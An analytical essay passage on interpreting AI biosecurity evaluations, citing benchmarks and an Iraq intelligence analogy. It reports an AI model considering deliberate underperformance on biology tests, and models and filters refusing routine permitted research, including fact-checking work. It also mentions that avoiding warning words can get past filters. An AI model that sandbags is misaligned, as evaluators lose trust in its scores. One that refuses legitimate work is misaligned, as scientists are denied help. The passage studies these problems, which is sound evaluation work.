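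The finding also depends on which version of the model is tested. Before OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio found that a variant without the external filters rarely refused one sensitive DNA-screening task. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every time. The update improved safety, but testing only the updated variant would have revealed nothing about the underlying model's ability.

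Weak elicitation lowers scores less visibly, because the model appears to attempt the task and fail. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites a UK AISI finding that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers give them larger budgets. A failure on a small budget may therefore only mean that the testers stopped too early.

A model might also fail on purpose. Anthropic saw a version of Claude Mythos 5 consider underperforming on a small share of biology tasks. But evaluators shouldn't treat a low score as a sign that a model is hiding something. Suppose, in the earlier biology example, that one dangerous model in ten deliberately scored low. A low score would then reduce the chance of uplift from 20% to about 11%, instead of to 4%. The possibility of deliberate failure makes a low score less reassuring, but the score is still evidence against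 uplift. If evaluators took high scores as evidence of danger and low scores as evidence of deception, no result could reassure them. They need separate evidence of deception, such as reasoning in which the model plans to fail.

Repeated alarms can make people stop listening. It is hard to measure how often this happens, but sceptics had good grounds to doubt the early work on AI and biology, which contained strong warnings but had no control groups. People who remember those studies may be too quick to dismiss a newer one. Past false alarms are a good reason to distrust the methods behind them, but they are weak evidence about how a much more capable model would perform in a properly controlled trial.

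Concentrating on one worst case can also make other dangers look smaller. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity specialist. They argue that the field focuses too much on a lone terrorist with a pandemic virus and leaves states and organised groups "dangerously under-examined". They also point out that chemical weapons, explosives and agents that don't spread between people involve different technical steps. A model that passes every pandemic test could therefore still be dangerous in ways nobody has checked.

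### What does excessive caution cost biologists?

A filter that treats every mention of a dangerous virus as a threat blocks a lot of ordinary science. *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology*, from the biology software company LatchBio, introduces BioSecBench-Refusal, a set of 107 tasks intended to measure this. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks, based on published research, and 46 "red-team" tasks, in which a fictional project conceals a biological hazard. LatchBio then tested 16 combinations of AI models and the software that operates them.

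Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused the routine tasks more often than the hazardous ones. Those that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (a correlation of 0.91), so the differences in strictness mostly reflected a general tendency to refuse. The routine tasks contained many words such as "pathogen", while the hazardous tasks were written to avoid obvious warning words. LatchBio concludes that the safeguards were reacting mainly to vocabulary.

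On this test, a refusal can count slightly in a user's favour. If a system refused 40% of routine tasks and 30% of hazardous ones, a refusal would have a likelihood ratio of 0.75 as evidence of a hazard. That would not hold for all real requests, because the test included no openly malicious ones, which filters should catch much more easily. The results do show that a person who knows which words to avoid may get past the filters more easily than an honest virologist.

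Much of the blocking came from filters outside the model. GPT-5.5's external filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model itself refused only 4%. When LatchBio asked models to judge whether a task was safe instead of carrying it out, GPT-5.5 and Grok still rejected only 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. LatchBio calls these figures preliminary because the filters blocked so many tasks that the models had few left to judge.

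Researchers describe the same problem in their own work. Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, LatchBio's partner on the benchmark, told the company that using frontier AI for bioengineering in May 2026 was a daily experience "of frustration". Boyle and LatchBio both have an interest in fewer restrictions, but scientists who work on safety have run into these restrictions too. Turner asked Claude agents to check the facts in a review of AI biosecurity research. The agents worked well at first, but nearly every model Turner tried eventually refused, and Turner had to finish by hand. Such refusals make it harder to find mistakes in the research that developers need to improve their safeguards.

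A useful test of safeguards has to count both failures to refuse and unnecessary refusals. SecureBio's BioTIER does this with 542 questions, divided into those that a model should refuse and those that it should answer. A developer that tested only the first group could get a perfect score with a model that refused every biology question.

### Iraq before 1991 and before 2003

American intelligence on Iraq erred in both directions. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq's nuclear programme was much larger and more advanced than the agencies had thought before the war. Ten years later, Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded that they were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. Experts at the US Department of Energy thought the tubes were a better match for ordinary artillery rockets, which Iraq already made from tubes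 of the same size. In 2005, an official American commission found that they were for rockets.

The tubes were dual-use because engineers might have been able to adapt them for centrifuges, so analysts couldn't rule out a nuclear purpose. But they still had to ask how likely a centrifuge programme was to order these particular tubes, compared with a rocket factory that already used them.

The commission found that analysts had in effect reversed the burden of proof by wanting evidence that Iraq did not have such weapons. Lord Butler's British inquiry of 2004 also noticed an overreaction to earlier mistakes, and warned that worst-case estimates could become accepted wisdom once they lost their caveats. The failure before 1991 was a good reason to look harder for hidden programmes, much as evaluators look harder for a model's hidden abilities in a worst-case test, but it did not make the tubes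 better evidence of a nuclear programme.
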